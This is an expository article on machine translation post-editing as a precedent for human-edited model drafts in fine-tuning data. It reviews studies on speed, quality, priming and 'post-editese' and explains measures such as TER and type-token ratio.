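# Machine translation post-editing as a precedent for human-edited model drafts

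## Post-editing in translation and edited drafts in fine-tuning

In machine translation post-editing, a person corrects a machine's translation to produce the final text, rather than translating from the source text alone. Translation companies took up post-editing because it is faster, and researchers have been comparing its results with those of from-scratch translation since at least 2009.

Developers of language models now face a similar choice when they collect example responses to teach a model how to respond to requests. A person can write each example or correct a draft written by a model. Correcting a draft looks a lot like post-editing. If working from a draft changes translations in ways nobody asked for, it may do the same to the examples, and then to the model trained on them.

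Early machine translation systems applied hand-written rules and dictionaries. Later, statistical systems chose phrases according to how often they matched in existing translations. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) dates the arrival of neural machine translation tools to 2016 and generative AI tools to 2022. Some post-editors now correct the output of the same general-purpose language models used in chatbots, so their work has become more similar to editing drafts for fine-tuning.

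### What a post-editor does

A post-editor usually works sentence by sentence, with the source text next to the machine's translation. For each sentence, the editor decides whether to leave the translation alone, repair it, or delete it and translate from scratch. The editor can go wrong either by missing a mistake or by spoiling something that was right.

In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) gave twelve master's students in translation a typical post-editing task. The students had 110 minutes to do a full post-edit of GPT-5.0's French translation of a British newspaper editorial about the future of the European Union. The editorial was 594 words long in English. The students could look up anything on the internet but could not use another machine translation tool.

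In the translation trade, "full" post-editing aims for the standard of a human translation, in style as well as accuracy. Light post-editing aims only for acceptable text. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) quotes the brief for one light job, which asked translators for "only the minimal postediting necessary to achieve an acceptable translation quality". Under such a brief, translators should leave an awkward but correct sentence as it is.

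Some readers prefer light post-edits. Toral describes a 2009 experiment in which Lynne Bowker showed short government texts to members of Canada's French- and English-speaking minorities. Each text came in four versions: a from-scratch translation, a full post-edit, a light post-edit and raw machine output. Participants also considered the time and cost of each version. Of the English speakers, 49% chose the light post-edit, 38% the full one and only 8% the from-scratch translation. Among the French speakers, 71% chose the from-scratch version, but half of that group worked with language for a living, and without them the figure fell to 56%. What counts as good enough evidently depends on the reader and on who is paying. The same applies to fine-tuning data, where instructions to "fix what is wrong" and to "make this as good as you can" would produce different examples from the same drafts.

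### The standard for post-editing

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets requirements for the process of full post-editing by humans, and for the competences of the people who do it, in ISO 18587, *Translation services — Post-editing of machine translation output — Requirements* (2017). The standard does not cover light post-editing. The 2017 first edition is still current, but a revision is well advanced. The German standards body, DIN, published the draft as *Translation services* (2026) and took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

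The new draft replaces "machine translation output" in the title with "non-human translation output". According to ATC, a British association of translation companies, the revisers wanted this wording to include generative AI and large language models. They had at first dropped it because they understood that the rules did not allow a new title for an existing standard. DIN's published summary also uses the phrase "human post-editing", without the word "full". The standard may therefore cover light post-editing, but a summary is weak evidence of this.

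### How common it is

The European Language Industry Survey polls translation companies, freelancers and others every year. In the 2025 edition (ELIS, 2025), language companies attributed 27% of their revenue to post-editing, up seven percentage points from the year before, and 37% to human translation. Freelancers in the survey complained that clients pay lower rates for post-editing. If so, post-editing probably accounts for a larger share of the words translated than of revenue.

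The survey reports higher figures for machine translation use in general, at 50% of companies' projects and 54% of freelancers'. These are not rates of post-editing, because a translator can consult machine output without editing it. For freelancers, the closer figure is the 24% of projects that clients had machine-translated before handing them over. The share of freelancers who used machine translation on their own initiative rose from 58% to 69% in a year. Companies reported using AI in 34% of projects, and across the industry one of the most common uses of generative AI was as a substitute for dedicated machine translation.

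British figures are close to the European ones. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2025 survey by Sakamoto and colleagues in which post-editing made up 23.5% of translators' work on average. Almost two-thirds of the respondents put the share below a quarter, while nearly a fifth put it above half. In Quebec, where Bowker and Rodrigues ran their own survey at the end of 2025, more translators agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. All these surveys rely on volunteers, and most ELIS responses come from smaller companies. Still, it is fair to estimate that post-editing makes up about a quarter of professional translation work and that its share is rising.

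### Measuring an edit

Suppose a machine has translated a French sentence like this:

> The commission will publish its report final in early next week.

The post-editor corrects it to a sentence of ten words:

> The committee will publish its final report early next week.

The usual measure of how much has changed is the translation edit rate (TER). It is the smallest number of word edits that turns one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference text, which here is the corrected version. An edit can insert, delete or replace a single word, or move a word or a run of words. The example needs three edits: replacing "commission" with "committee", moving "final" in front of "report", and deleting "in".

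TER = 3 edits / 10 words = 0.3

Now suppose that a second translator, who never saw the machine's version, renders the same French sentence as:

> The committee's final report is due out early next week.

This also has ten words and is just as good. But turning the machine's version into it takes at least seven edits (four replacements, two deletions and an insertion), so the edit rate is 0.7.

Researchers who study priming, a draft's influence on its editor's wording, look for gaps like the one between 0.3 and 0.7, where edited text is closer to the draft than unaided text is. One invented sentence proves nothing, so a real test needs many sentences, with several translators editing drafts and several working unaided. It also has to account for the brief, because an editor told to change as little as possible will stay close to the draft whether or not it has influenced how they think the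 sentence should read.

A low edit rate is not a sign of quality either, because it can result from a careless editor as well as a good draft. If the post-editor had overlooked "commission", the rate would have dropped to 0.2 and the translation would have been wrong.

### Where fine-tuning examples come from

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. This makes it good at continuing documents but not yet reliable at doing what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a later and much smaller round of training, addresses this. Developers collect prompts, each with a target response, and train the model to give each token of the target a higher probability.

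SFT doesn't distinguish between the parts of a target that a person thought about and the parts they let stand. A model fine-tuned on the corrected sentence above learns from all ten words, although nine were already in the machine's draft and only "committee" is new.

Developers can get a target response in three ways. A person can write it, which is slow and expensive but avoids the influence of any particular draft. A model can write it cheaply, and developers then usually filter the results. Or a person can edit a model's draft, which developers hope will add human judgement at a cost closer to that of model output.

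Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an editing step. Annotators compared two models' responses to the same prompt and recorded how much better the preferred one was. They could then improve the preferred response by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst: the edited version, the preferred original and the rejected response. Meta used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, a dataset released in 2025, also includes chatbot responses that people edited.

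The human edits in Llama 3 served mainly as preference data, and the SFT targets came largely from models. For many prompts, the model wrote several candidates, typically 10 to 30, and the reward model picked the best. This matters for the comparison with translation because preference training teaches a model to favour one output over another. When the pair is a draft and its edited version, the model learns mostly from what the editor changed and much less from the wording both versions share. In SFT, that shared wording makes up most of what the model learns from, so concerns about what editors leave unchanged apply mainly to SFT.

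### Three links from draft to model

The case for treating post-editing as a precedent is a chain of three claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

The claim about priming is that people who see a draft write something different from what they would have written without it. A 2013 experiment at Stanford found evidence for this in translation. In fine-tuning, the draft may have more influence. A source text fixes what a translation has to convey, so any two translations of it will overlap a good deal. A prompt such as "How should I prepare for a job interview?" leaves most of the content open, and a draft answer can settle which points to include and in what order before the editor has considered any others.

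The finished text bears measurable marks of how it was produced. Linguists use the term "translationese" for the traits that distinguish translations from texts first written in the same language. According to Toral, translations tend to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit, and they keep some features of the source language. The question for post-editing is whether a machine draft adds further traits, which researchers call "post-editese".

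Studies that count errors have generally found post-edited translations to be as good as from-scratch ones, or better. In a 2017 study that Toral reviews, Daems and colleagues asked translation students to pick out the post-edited texts among Dutch translations of English news, and built a classifier with 55 linguistic features to do the same. Neither approach found evidence of post-editese. But error counts miss some differences. A text can be free of mistakes and still use a narrower vocabulary than a translator would have used unaided, and nobody would notice from reading a page of it.

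**From text to trained model.** A model trained on edited text behaves differently from one trained on text that people wrote from scratch. To test this, researchers have to train models on both kinds of text and compare their outputs. Most translation studies test only the first two links, reasonably, because a translation is normally meant for a reader.

The last link does not follow from the other two. Traits that are detectable in a corpus may be too faint to alter a model, or other training may remove them. But there is also reason to expect these traits to add up, because editors who all start from one model's drafts leave the same habits in place. Human writers have different habits, which partly cancel when a developer pools their work.

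The source of the drafts should also matter. If they come from the model being fine-tuned, the unedited wording is already probable for that model, so training on it changes little and most of the new information is in the edits. If they come from a different model, the unedited wording is also new, and SFT will teach the other model's phrasing along with the corrections.

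## The 2013 Stanford experiment on speed, quality and priming

To find out whether a draft changes what an editor writes, researchers need to compare the result with what similar people write without a draft. Green, Heer and Manning made that comparison in a 2013 experiment at Stanford University, reported in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*. Earlier trials had produced conflicting results on quality. Post-editing saved time at both the software company Autodesk and the language technology company Tilde, but the error rate fell at Autodesk and rose at Tilde. Neither company reported whether its results were statistically significant.

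The Stanford researchers hired 48 self-described professional translators through an online marketplace, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. All translated the same 27 English sentences, which came from Wikipedia articles on the 1896 Olympics, the Japanese flag, schizophrenia and the infinite monkey theorem. Each translator did some sentences unaided and the rest from drafts produced by Google Translate in March 2012. The researchers randomised which sentences came with a draft and whether a translator began with or without drafts. Nobody translated the same sentence twice, since the first attempt would have influenced the second.

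The draft appeared in the box where the translator typed, and the translator could submit it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Translators could use dictionaries but not other machine translation. They saw the sentences in their original order but could not view the whole document or return to a sentence after submitting it.

### Time and quality

Some translators are faster than others and some sentences are harder, so Green and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which give each translator and each sentence a separate baseline when estimating the effect of the draft. They then tested whether including the draft improved the model's fit to the data. A larger χ² in the table means a clearer improvement.

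| Target language | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | χ² = 7.54, p < 0.01 | χ² = 16.09, p < 0.001 |
| French | χ² = 10.12, p < 0.01 | χ² = 15.24, p < 0.001 |
| German | χ² = 19.69, p < 0.001 | χ² = 4.03, p < 0.05 |
| All three together | χ² = 11.58, p < 0.001 | χ² = 32.47, p < 0.001 |

These results all favoured post-editing. They are evidence that the differences were real, but not of how large they were. However, Green and colleagues report that six of the 16 German translators were faster, on average, without drafts.

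The quality scores came from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Sixteen translations of a sentence make 120 pairs, and the researchers asked for three judgements of each pair. Workers saw the English sentence, a human reference translation and the two candidates, then picked the better candidate or called a tie. An algorithm turned the judgements into a ranking of the 16 translations.

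### The test for priming

Green and colleagues then asked whether the drafts had primed the translators. For each sentence, they calculated the average edit distance, a measure closely related to TER, from Google's draft to the post-edited versions and to the unaided versions. In all three languages, the post-edited versions were closer to the draft (p < 0.001).

The comparison with the unaided group makes this evidence of priming. If the researchers had measured only the post-edited translations and found them close to the draft, the draft might have swayed the editors, or it might have been so good that any competent translator would have written much the same thing. A plain sentence about the first modern Olympics, for example, leaves few options in French. The unaided translators never saw the draft, so their work shows how much overlap arises without its influence. A good draft would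 be close to both groups' work, but its quality alone would not make it closer to the post-edited translations.

This test cannot show why the translators stayed close to the draft. Some may have stopped thinking of alternatives once they had read it, while others may have had a different wording in mind but decided it was not worth typing for a fixed fee. A model trained on the result gets the draft's wording either way, but the reason matters to anyone trying to reduce the effect. Better pay might help with translators who kept their own wording to themselves and do nothing for those who had stopped thinking of alternatives.

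The size of the effect is harder to trust than its direction. The test statistics were t = 68.45 for Arabic, 39.02 for French and 55.65 for German. In a paired test, dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs gives the average difference in standard deviations. With 27 sentences:

68.45 / √27 ≈ 13.2

The equivalent figures are 7.5 for French and 10.7 for German. For these to be right, the draft must have influenced translators by almost the same amount on every sentence. That would be odd, since the sentences averaged about 22 words and the longest had 43. The paper does not report the distances, so readers cannot use it to check the figures.

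Although the draft primed the translators, their edited versions differed from both the draft and the unaided translations. The edited versions were closer to the draft. One French draft translated "train of thought" using *train*, the French word for a railway train. The translator replaced this with *fil*, "thread", and made the subject and verb plural, but kept the rest of the draft's phrasing.

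### Less typing, longer pauses

The researchers also logged keyboard and mouse activity. Unaided translators tended to read first, then type, then revise. When they had a draft, these phases ran together and they used the keyboard and mouse much less overall. They paused less often, but their pauses were longer on average and took up more of the total time. Green and colleagues call post-editing "a more passive activity", at least in terms of input device use. A long pause could mean that the translator was carefully comparing the draft with the source, or it could mean very little, and there is no way to tell which from the logs.

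Most of the translators (56%) called the drafts useful, while 15% disagreed. Asked which condition had let them work fastest, 69% chose post-editing. The drafts were Google's, but one translator, who did not know this, praised them as far better than Google's.

Green and colleagues proposed retraining translation systems on the edited translations, which they thought could create a "virtuous cycle" in which people improve the machine's output and the machine learns from the improvements. They suggested training on the new words, phrases and word orders in the finished translations, and on a record of the editing operations. This anticipates the choice between SFT on the finished text and preference training on what the editor changed. The experiment included no retraining, so it could not show whether the cycle would work.

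### How good is the evidence on quality?

The finding that post-editing improved quality is weaker than the finding on priming, mainly because of how the researchers measured quality. The raters judged one sentence at a time, so they could not notice a term that changed halfway through a text or a paragraph that read badly as a whole. They were not experts, though Green and colleagues cite evidence that pooled lay judgements can approach expert levels of agreement. The reference translation may also have led them to favour candidates that resembled it, or to check meaning rather than style.

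The working conditions may also have held the unaided translators back. Translators working from scratch normally read ahead and revise the text as a whole, but this experiment prevented both.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Quality and Machine Translation* (Fiederer and O’Brien, 2009), measured accuracy, clarity and style separately. It used 30 sentences from an English software manual, each with three from-scratch German translations and three post-edits. Eleven raters, many of them newly trained translators, scored all six versions on four-point scales without knowing that a machine had been involved. The post-edits scored higher on accuracy (3.47 to 3.32), almost the same on clarity (3.43 to 3.44) and lower on style (3.03 to 3.23). When the raters chose a favourite version of each sentence, 63% of their choices were from-scratch translations, and ten of the eleven raters chose from-scratch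 translations more often than post-edits.

Some of the loss in style may have come from the instructions rather than the drafts. Post-editors were told not to change accurate, acceptable text merely to improve its style, while the from-scratch translators had no such restriction.

The quality of the source text also affected the ratings. Half of the sentences contained features that tend to confuse translation software, such as slang or bad grammar. For these, the from-scratch translations scored higher for clarity and style, with no significant difference in accuracy. The researchers had removed the known problems from the other half, and for those sentences the post-edits scored higher for both clarity and accuracy. Ratings of post-edits therefore depend partly on the quality of the machine draft.

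### Neural drafts

Neural systems produced more fluent drafts than the systems in these two experiments. Jia, Carl and Wang (2019), in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, tested Google's neural system with 30 translation students in China. The English texts, to be translated into Chinese, were a patient leaflet, a dishwasher manual and two drinks companies' brochures. For each text, half the students translated from scratch and the other half post-edited. Screen recordings showed that six students had secretly used machine translation in the from-scratch tasks, so the researchers discarded that work.

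Post-editing saved more than three seconds per word on the leaflet and the manual, but the saving on the brochures was not statistically significant. The students also spent less time pausing per word when they post-edited. This does not necessarily contradict the Stanford result, because Jia and colleagues measured total pause time per source word, while Green and colleagues measured the average length of a pause and the share of working time spent pausing. A post-editor can make fewer, longer pauses and still spend less time pausing overall.

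Four experienced evaluators then compared three from-scratch translations, three post-edits and the raw machine output for 22 sentences from the manual and one of the brochures. They found no significant difference in fluency or accuracy between the post-edits and the from-scratch translations. But when they had to choose the best version, they picked from-scratch translations 60.2% of the time and post-edits 33.7%, almost the same split as in the German experiment. In 15 cases, several versions tied on both fluency and accuracy, and in 11 of these the evaluators chose a from-scratch translation.

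The evaluators agreed on scores only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Scores that noisy could hide a real difference, so the tie on fluency and accuracy is weak evidence that the two methods were equally good. The preference is harder to dismiss, because random choices would tend to split evenly. But it comes from the work of six students, and their post-editing guidelines also allowed a style below that of a native-speaking translator. Neither experiment shows whether editors told to perfect the style would have closed the gap.

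In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison with 18 professionals, three for each of six languages. The source material was English Wikipedia-style text, divided into documents of three to five sentences. For every document and language, one translator worked from scratch, another edited a draft from Google Translate and a third edited one from mBART-50, an open-source system. The translators rotated between these roles and did not know that there were two systems. The researchers asked them for translations of publishable quality.

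The table gives the median number of source words translated per minute, with the median speed-up over translating from scratch in brackets. Sarti and colleagues calculated the speed-ups separately, so these do not match the ratios between the words-per-minute figures.

| Target language | From scratch | Google draft | mBART-50 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 (+84%) | 16.3 (+10%) |
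| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 (+119%) | 21.7 (+61%) |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 (+96%) | 15.6 (+95%) |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 (+34%) | 21.0 (+12%) |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 (+71%) | 9.8 (+14%) |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 (+32%) | 11.1 (+23%) |

Both kinds of draft saved time in every language, but the saving ranged from about a tenth of the time to more than half. In a mixed-effects model, post-editing was again faster, and Google's drafts saved more time than mBART-50's. Four of the 18 translators nevertheless felt post-editing had slowed them down.

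Sarti and colleagues did not assess the quality of the finished translations, so their results cannot settle the dispute over style. They found that translators working from Google's drafts left roughly a quarter of sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. If a developer used the Dutch and Italian texts for SFT, about a quarter of the target sentences would be unedited machine output.

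One of their examples shows how a draft's wording can survive a competent edit. The English sentence described inland waterways as "a good theme to base a holiday around". The Italian who translated it from scratch wrote *un ottimo punto di partenza* ("an excellent starting point"). The mBART-50 draft had the literal *un buon tema* ("a good theme"), followed by an awkward verb. The post-editor fixed the verb but kept *un buon tema*.

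### Drafts from language models

Language models have since improved machine drafts again. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) cites three studies in which language models' translations of single sentences approached or surpassed human work. Better drafts leave an editor fewer errors to correct, but also fewer reasons to depart from the machine's wording.

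The largest randomised trial of speed is reported in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024). Merali assigned 300 translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Translators with a model averaged 413.8 seconds per task, compared with 600.7 seconds for those without. Professional graders gave AI-assisted work 4.71 out of 7 and unaided work 4.51, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the translators with AI, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time by 12.3% and added 0.25 points to the grade. The participants had a model to help them rather than a fixed draft to correct, so the trial is evidence about AI assistance in general and only indirectly about post-editing.

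In a much smaller experiment, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025), in *Extending CREAMT*, had four professionals translate parts of a Margaret Atwood novel into Italian. Translating from scratch took 115.68 minutes in total. Editing GPT-4's drafts took 64.33 minutes, but editing the older GPT-3.5's drafts took 119.74, even though the GPT-3.5 drafts generally needed the fewest edits. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that these edits were more complex or time-consuming. They checked quality only with automatic metrics. On different versions of one metric, COMET, the from-scratch text came first in one table and last in another, so it is hard to draw any conclusion about quality.

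*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) reports a less favourable human assessment of post-editing. Professional literary translators translated poems, short stories and thrillers, either from scratch or by editing GPT-4o drafts. The post-edits had more errors in seven of the nine comparisons, and about 80 errors in total, against about 50 in the from-scratch versions. These counts include faults of style, which the Stanford experiment did not measure separately. But the passages averaged only about 150 words, and the translators who produced the texts also marked the errors.

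## Toral's 2019 measurements of post-edited language

Toral used a computer to compare post-edits with from-scratch translations on four measures, looking for differences that readers would miss. The study also applied the measures to the raw machine drafts. A difference that comes from the drafts should be stronger there than in the post-edits.

### Three datasets

Toral worked with three existing datasets, each with a different weakness.

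The oldest dataset, Taraxü, contains news sentences, with 272 translated from English into German, 240 from German into English and 101 from Spanish into German. Professional translators lightly edited drafts from statistical and rule-based systems. The articles were originally written in Czech. The post-editors worked from English, German or Spanish versions, while the from-scratch translators worked from the Czech, so some of the differences between their translations may reflect differences between their sources.

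The IWSLT dataset consists of 600 subtitle sentences, translated from English into German and French. Professionals lightly edited drafts from statistical and neural systems. Volunteers for TED, the conference organisation, translated the sentences from scratch, and TED accepted anyone fluent in both languages. Any difference between the edited and from-scratch translations could therefore be partly due to the translators' skill.

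The Microsoft dataset, 1,000 sentences of Chinese news translated into English, avoids both problems. Professionals produced the from-scratch translations and the post-edits, the source text was originally written in Chinese, and the brief was for full post-editing. Its weakness is that the translators edited drafts from Google Translate, while the raw machine output that Toral measured came from a different and better system. Researchers can use the dataset to compare post-edits with from-scratch translations, but not to measure how far the editors moved from their drafts.

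### Four measures

The type-token ratio measures lexical variety:

Type-token ratio = different words / all words

Suppose that a post-edited sentence reads:

> The storm caused problems for farmers and caused problems for the railways.

And that the from-scratch version reads:

> The storm caused problems for farmers and brought chaos to the railways.

Both versions have 12 words. The post-edit has eight different words, so its ratio is 8/12, or 0.67. The from-scratch version repeats only "the", so its ratio is 11/12, or 0.92. Ratios for whole texts are much lower because common words repeat. Toral's from-scratch translations scored between 0.14 and 0.31. For the same reason, the ratio can only fairly compare texts of similar length.

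Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, which means nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs:

Lexical density = content words / all words

Both storm sentences have seven content words out of twelve, a density of 0.58, so a text can repeat words without becoming less dense.

The length ratio compares a translation with its source, in characters:

Length ratio = |source length − translation length| / source length

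If the source sentence has 100 characters, translations of 120 and 80 characters both score 0.2. Toral averaged these scores over all the sentences. A low score means the translation is close in length to the source, which could be a sign of interference, the influence of the source language on the translation.

The last measure tests for interference in word order. Toral replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "the final report" became determiner, adjective, noun. In French, the adjective more often follows the noun. Toral then trained a simple language model for each language on part-of-speech sequences from about 100 megabytes of news. A model's perplexity on a text is higher when the text's sequences are harder for it to predict.

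Perplexity difference = perplexity under the source-language model − perplexity under the target-language model

A French translation of an English text might have a perplexity of 12 under the English model and 7 under the French one, a difference of 5. If the translator had kept more of the English word order, the English model's perplexity would be lower and the French model's higher, so the difference would be smaller. A small difference is therefore a sign of interference.

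### How much of the gap editors closed

Lexical variety gave the clearest pattern. In all six comparisons, raw machine output was the least varied and from-scratch translation the most, with post-edits in between. For the English–German subtitles, machine output was 10.93% below from-scratch translation and post-edits were 3.86% below. The editors had therefore closed about 65% of the gap:

(10.93 − 3.86) / 10.93 ≈ 0.65

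The table gives the same calculation for the other texts. The percentages for machine output and post-edits are differences from the from-scratch ratio.

| Texts | From-scratch ratio | Machine output | Post-edits | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English news | 0.26 | −2.94% | −2.05% | 30% |
| English–German news | 0.27 | −3.62% | −1.81% | 50% |
| Spanish–German news | 0.31 | −5.91% | −1.27% | 79% |
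| English–German subtitles | 0.20 | −10.93% | −3.86% | 65% |
| English–French subtitles | 0.16 | −6.04% | −1.17% | 81% |
| Chinese–English news | 0.14 | −6.96% | −4.76% | not comparable |

Apart from the English–German subtitles, the share ranges from 30% to 81%. The three figures from Taraxü are the least reliable because of the Czech sources. Toral's explanation is that machine translation systems favour the most frequent solutions in their training data. Editors put some variety back, but the draft primes them, as the Stanford experiment had shown, and this keeps them from restoring all of it.

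The remaining differences are small, but all except the Spanish–German one were statistically significant. If a from-scratch translation of German subtitles had 2,000 different words in 10,000 (a ratio of 0.20), a post-edit would have about 1,923. The largest difference was in the Chinese–English news, which has the cleanest comparison between post-edits and from-scratch translations and where the brief asked for full post-editing. Light editing or mismatched translators are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

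Post-edits of neural drafts were less varied than post-edits of statistical ones. Compared with texts translated from scratch, variety fell by 4.21% with neural drafts and 3.50% with statistical drafts in German, and by 1.88% and 0.70% in French. This is a little surprising, because the neural systems had done better on edit rate.

The word-order results were similar. Post-edits showed more interference than from-scratch translations in all six comparisons, and less than the machine output in all but the Chinese–English one. In the other five, editors closed between 59% and 82% of the gap between machine output and from-scratch translation. This time, post-edits of neural drafts were closer to from-scratch translation than post-edits of statistical drafts. In the German subtitles, they scored 3.41% below it, compared with 9.10% for the statistical drafts.

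The other two measures fit the explanation less well. Post-edits had lower lexical density than from-scratch translations in all six comparisons, but in three they also had lower density than the machine output. That should not happen if editors were only moving a draft part of the way towards a human translation. Post-edits were closer to the source in length than from-scratch translations in five comparisons, but further from it in the French subtitles. Toral suggests that the volunteers who translated these subtitles did so more literally than professionals would have. The biggest length effects, of 25% to 39%, were in Taraxü, where the from-scratch translators worked from a different text from the one whose length Toral used.

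Toral assumed that more varied and denser translations are better, but acknowledged that variety can conflict with consistency, especially in technical translation. For example, a manual that uses three names for the same valve has a higher type-token ratio than one that uses a single name, but is worse. None of Toral's texts were technical, but even in news the ratio does not measure whether a synonym is well chosen or needless.

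### Single texts and averages

In *Translationese and Post-editese*, Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017) did not find post-editese, which seems to contradict Toral's results. They compared 87 from-scratch translations with 87 post-edits of eight newspaper articles of about 150 words each. Professional translators and master's students produced the Dutch texts, aiming for publishable quality.

For the test with readers, the researchers chose the two best translations and the two best post-edits of each article. They showed these in pairs to 174 people, most of them aged 18 to 22, who marked any text they thought was a post-edit. The readers classified 697 of 1,392 texts correctly, or 50.1%, which is about what they would have achieved by guessing.

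The evidence from the classifier is much weaker. Daems and colleagues trained it on 158 texts and tested it on the remaining 16. Three versions classified nine, eight and seven of these correctly. But with so few texts, a classifier has to get at least 12 right before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A classifier with a true accuracy of 65% would reach 12 in fewer than a third of such tests. The researchers warn that they may have had too little data.

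Short texts also make post-editese hard to detect. If a 150-word article has 100 different words, a 4% drop removes four of them, and two translators can easily differ by more than that even when neither uses machine translation. Toral compared averages over hundreds of sentences, where much of this variation cancels out. Both results can therefore be right, since post-edits may be slightly less varied on average even though nobody can identify an individual one.

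The effect may be larger when many people edit the same drafts. Schumacher (2025), in *Exploration des répercussions de la TA neuronale sur la langue cible*, compared French translations of three short English texts by students in Belgium. In the 2018 group, the from-scratch translations totalled 9,778 words and used 954 different words, counting all forms of a word as one. Post-edits of drafts from DeepL, a neural system, totalled 9,712 words but used 658 different words, 31% fewer. In the 2021 group, the difference was 29%.

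The difference was much smaller when the ratio was averaged over shorter stretches of text, at 0.38 against 0.36 in 2018. This is probably because students who started from the same draft kept many of the same words, while those who translated from scratch made different choices. If so, each post-edit would look fairly normal on its own, and the uniformity would appear only when the post-edits were pooled. Fine-tuning data would normally include only one or two edits of each draft, so any such uniformity would have to come from habits that the model repeats across prompts.

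### The draft and the brief

Farrell looked for single phrases that could identify post-edits. He called them "machine translation markers", correct translations that appear more often in post-edits than in from-scratch work. In 2018, six professionals translated a Wikipedia text containing five instances of "there are" into Italian, three from scratch and three by post-editing a Google draft. None of the from-scratch translators used *ci sono*, the most common equivalent. All three post-editors left it in at least once, so counting it was enough to sort all six texts correctly.

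In *Current evidence of post-editese*, Farrell repeated the test in 2023 with about 40 students and drafts from DeepL, and the marker was less reliable. *Ci sono* made up 50% of the solutions in the from-scratch translations and 65% in the post-edits. Counting it identified 72% of the from-scratch translations and 75% of the post-edits. The drafts had also become more varied. In a longer test text, DeepL translated half of the instances of "there are" as *ci sono*, compared with 90% in a similar test in 2018. DeepL used eight different solutions in that text and Google Translate only three, so Google's drafts might have given a different result.

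Scourneau and De Faria Pires provide more direct evidence that the draft affects the post-edited text, because they deliberately varied the draft. Half of their 12 students edited a translation that GPT-5.0 had written from a plain request, and half edited one written from a request for lexical and syntactic variety. The drafts had type-token ratios of 0.506 and 0.534, and the post-edits averaged 0.503 and 0.530, so almost all of the difference in vocabulary remained after editing. The drafts also differed in how closely they followed the English sentence structure, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after editing.

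Translation systems can also differ in the traits they leave in post-edited text. When Schumacher's students edited DeepL's drafts, their texts used fewer different words than when they edited the other systems' drafts, but the sentence structures were further from the English. This matches Toral's finding that neural drafts narrowed the vocabulary more and interfered with word order less. Volkart and Bouillon (2023), in *Are post-editese features really universal?*, tested four proposed features of post-editese on two language pairs and three systems. Both the language pair and the system could greatly affect the results, which counts against the idea that all post-edited texts share the same features.

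The instructions also make a difference. Farrell points out that ISO 18587 recommends using as much of the machine output as possible. *Ci sono* is a good translation, so an editor who followed this advice strictly would leave every instance of it. Farrell's students did not have this guideline and were told only to match a human translation fit for publication. They replaced some instances and still took 40% to 48% less time than they did translating from scratch.

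*What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?* (Castilho, Resende and Mitkov, 2019) compared light and full post-editing of translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese. A different professional and student did each type. The light editors changed very little, with edit rates of about 0.02. In full post-editing, the student's edit rate was 0.09 and the professional's was 0.25.

Portuguese often omits subject pronouns that English requires. Castilho and colleagues scored each version for how far its pronoun use departed from the English, with 0 meaning no difference. In the news texts, the machine output scored 0.49 and the from-scratch translation 0.61. Both light edits scored 0.48 or 0.49. The student's full edit scored 0.50, and the professional's scored 0.67. Because there was only one person in each condition, we can't separate the effect of the brief from that of the individual.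 But the results suggest that asking for a full edit is not enough if the editor hardly changes the draft.

In the same news texts, the results for lexical variety were the opposite of Toral's. The from-scratch translation had a type-token ratio of 0.47, while the machine output and all four post-edits had 0.49. This contradicts the claim that post-editing always reduces variety, but it fits the idea that editors keep a draft's level of variety, whether higher or lower than a human translator's. However, the differences are tiny, and Castilho and colleagues did not test them for significance.

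### Text type and professional work

Results can also differ between two novels. Castilho and Resende (2021), in *Post-editese in Literary Translations*, studied Portuguese versions of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the thriller *The Girl on the Train*. They found evidence of post-editese only in the thriller, where the post-edits were more like the machine output than the from-scratch translation. *Alice* is full of wordplay, which machines translate badly. In the 2019 study, the professional doing a full edit had an edit rate of 0.49 on *Alice* and 0.21 on the news. Less of a draft's wording is likely to survive that much rewriting.

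Experiments like these usually have people translate the same text both from scratch and by post-editing, which translation departments have no reason to do. In *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context*, Volkart and Bouillon (2022) instead compared English-to-French press releases that the European Investment Bank had translated from scratch, before it adopted neural machine translation, with others it post-edited afterwards. The post-edits had a 6.08% lower type-token ratio than the from-scratch translations, but their English sources were already 4.38% less varied, which could account for most of the difference. The post-edits were 37% longer than their sources, while the from-scratch translations were 31% longer. In most of Toral's comparisons, post-edits had stayed closer to the source's length than from-scratch translations did.

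For a later study, Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, used a measure that depends less on the source texts. Word translation entropy shows how varied the translations of a given source word are. If *p* is the share of occurrences that a translation accounts for, then:

Entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

A word that always has the same translation scores 0. A word with two equally common translations scores 1, and one with a 90–10 split scores 0.47.

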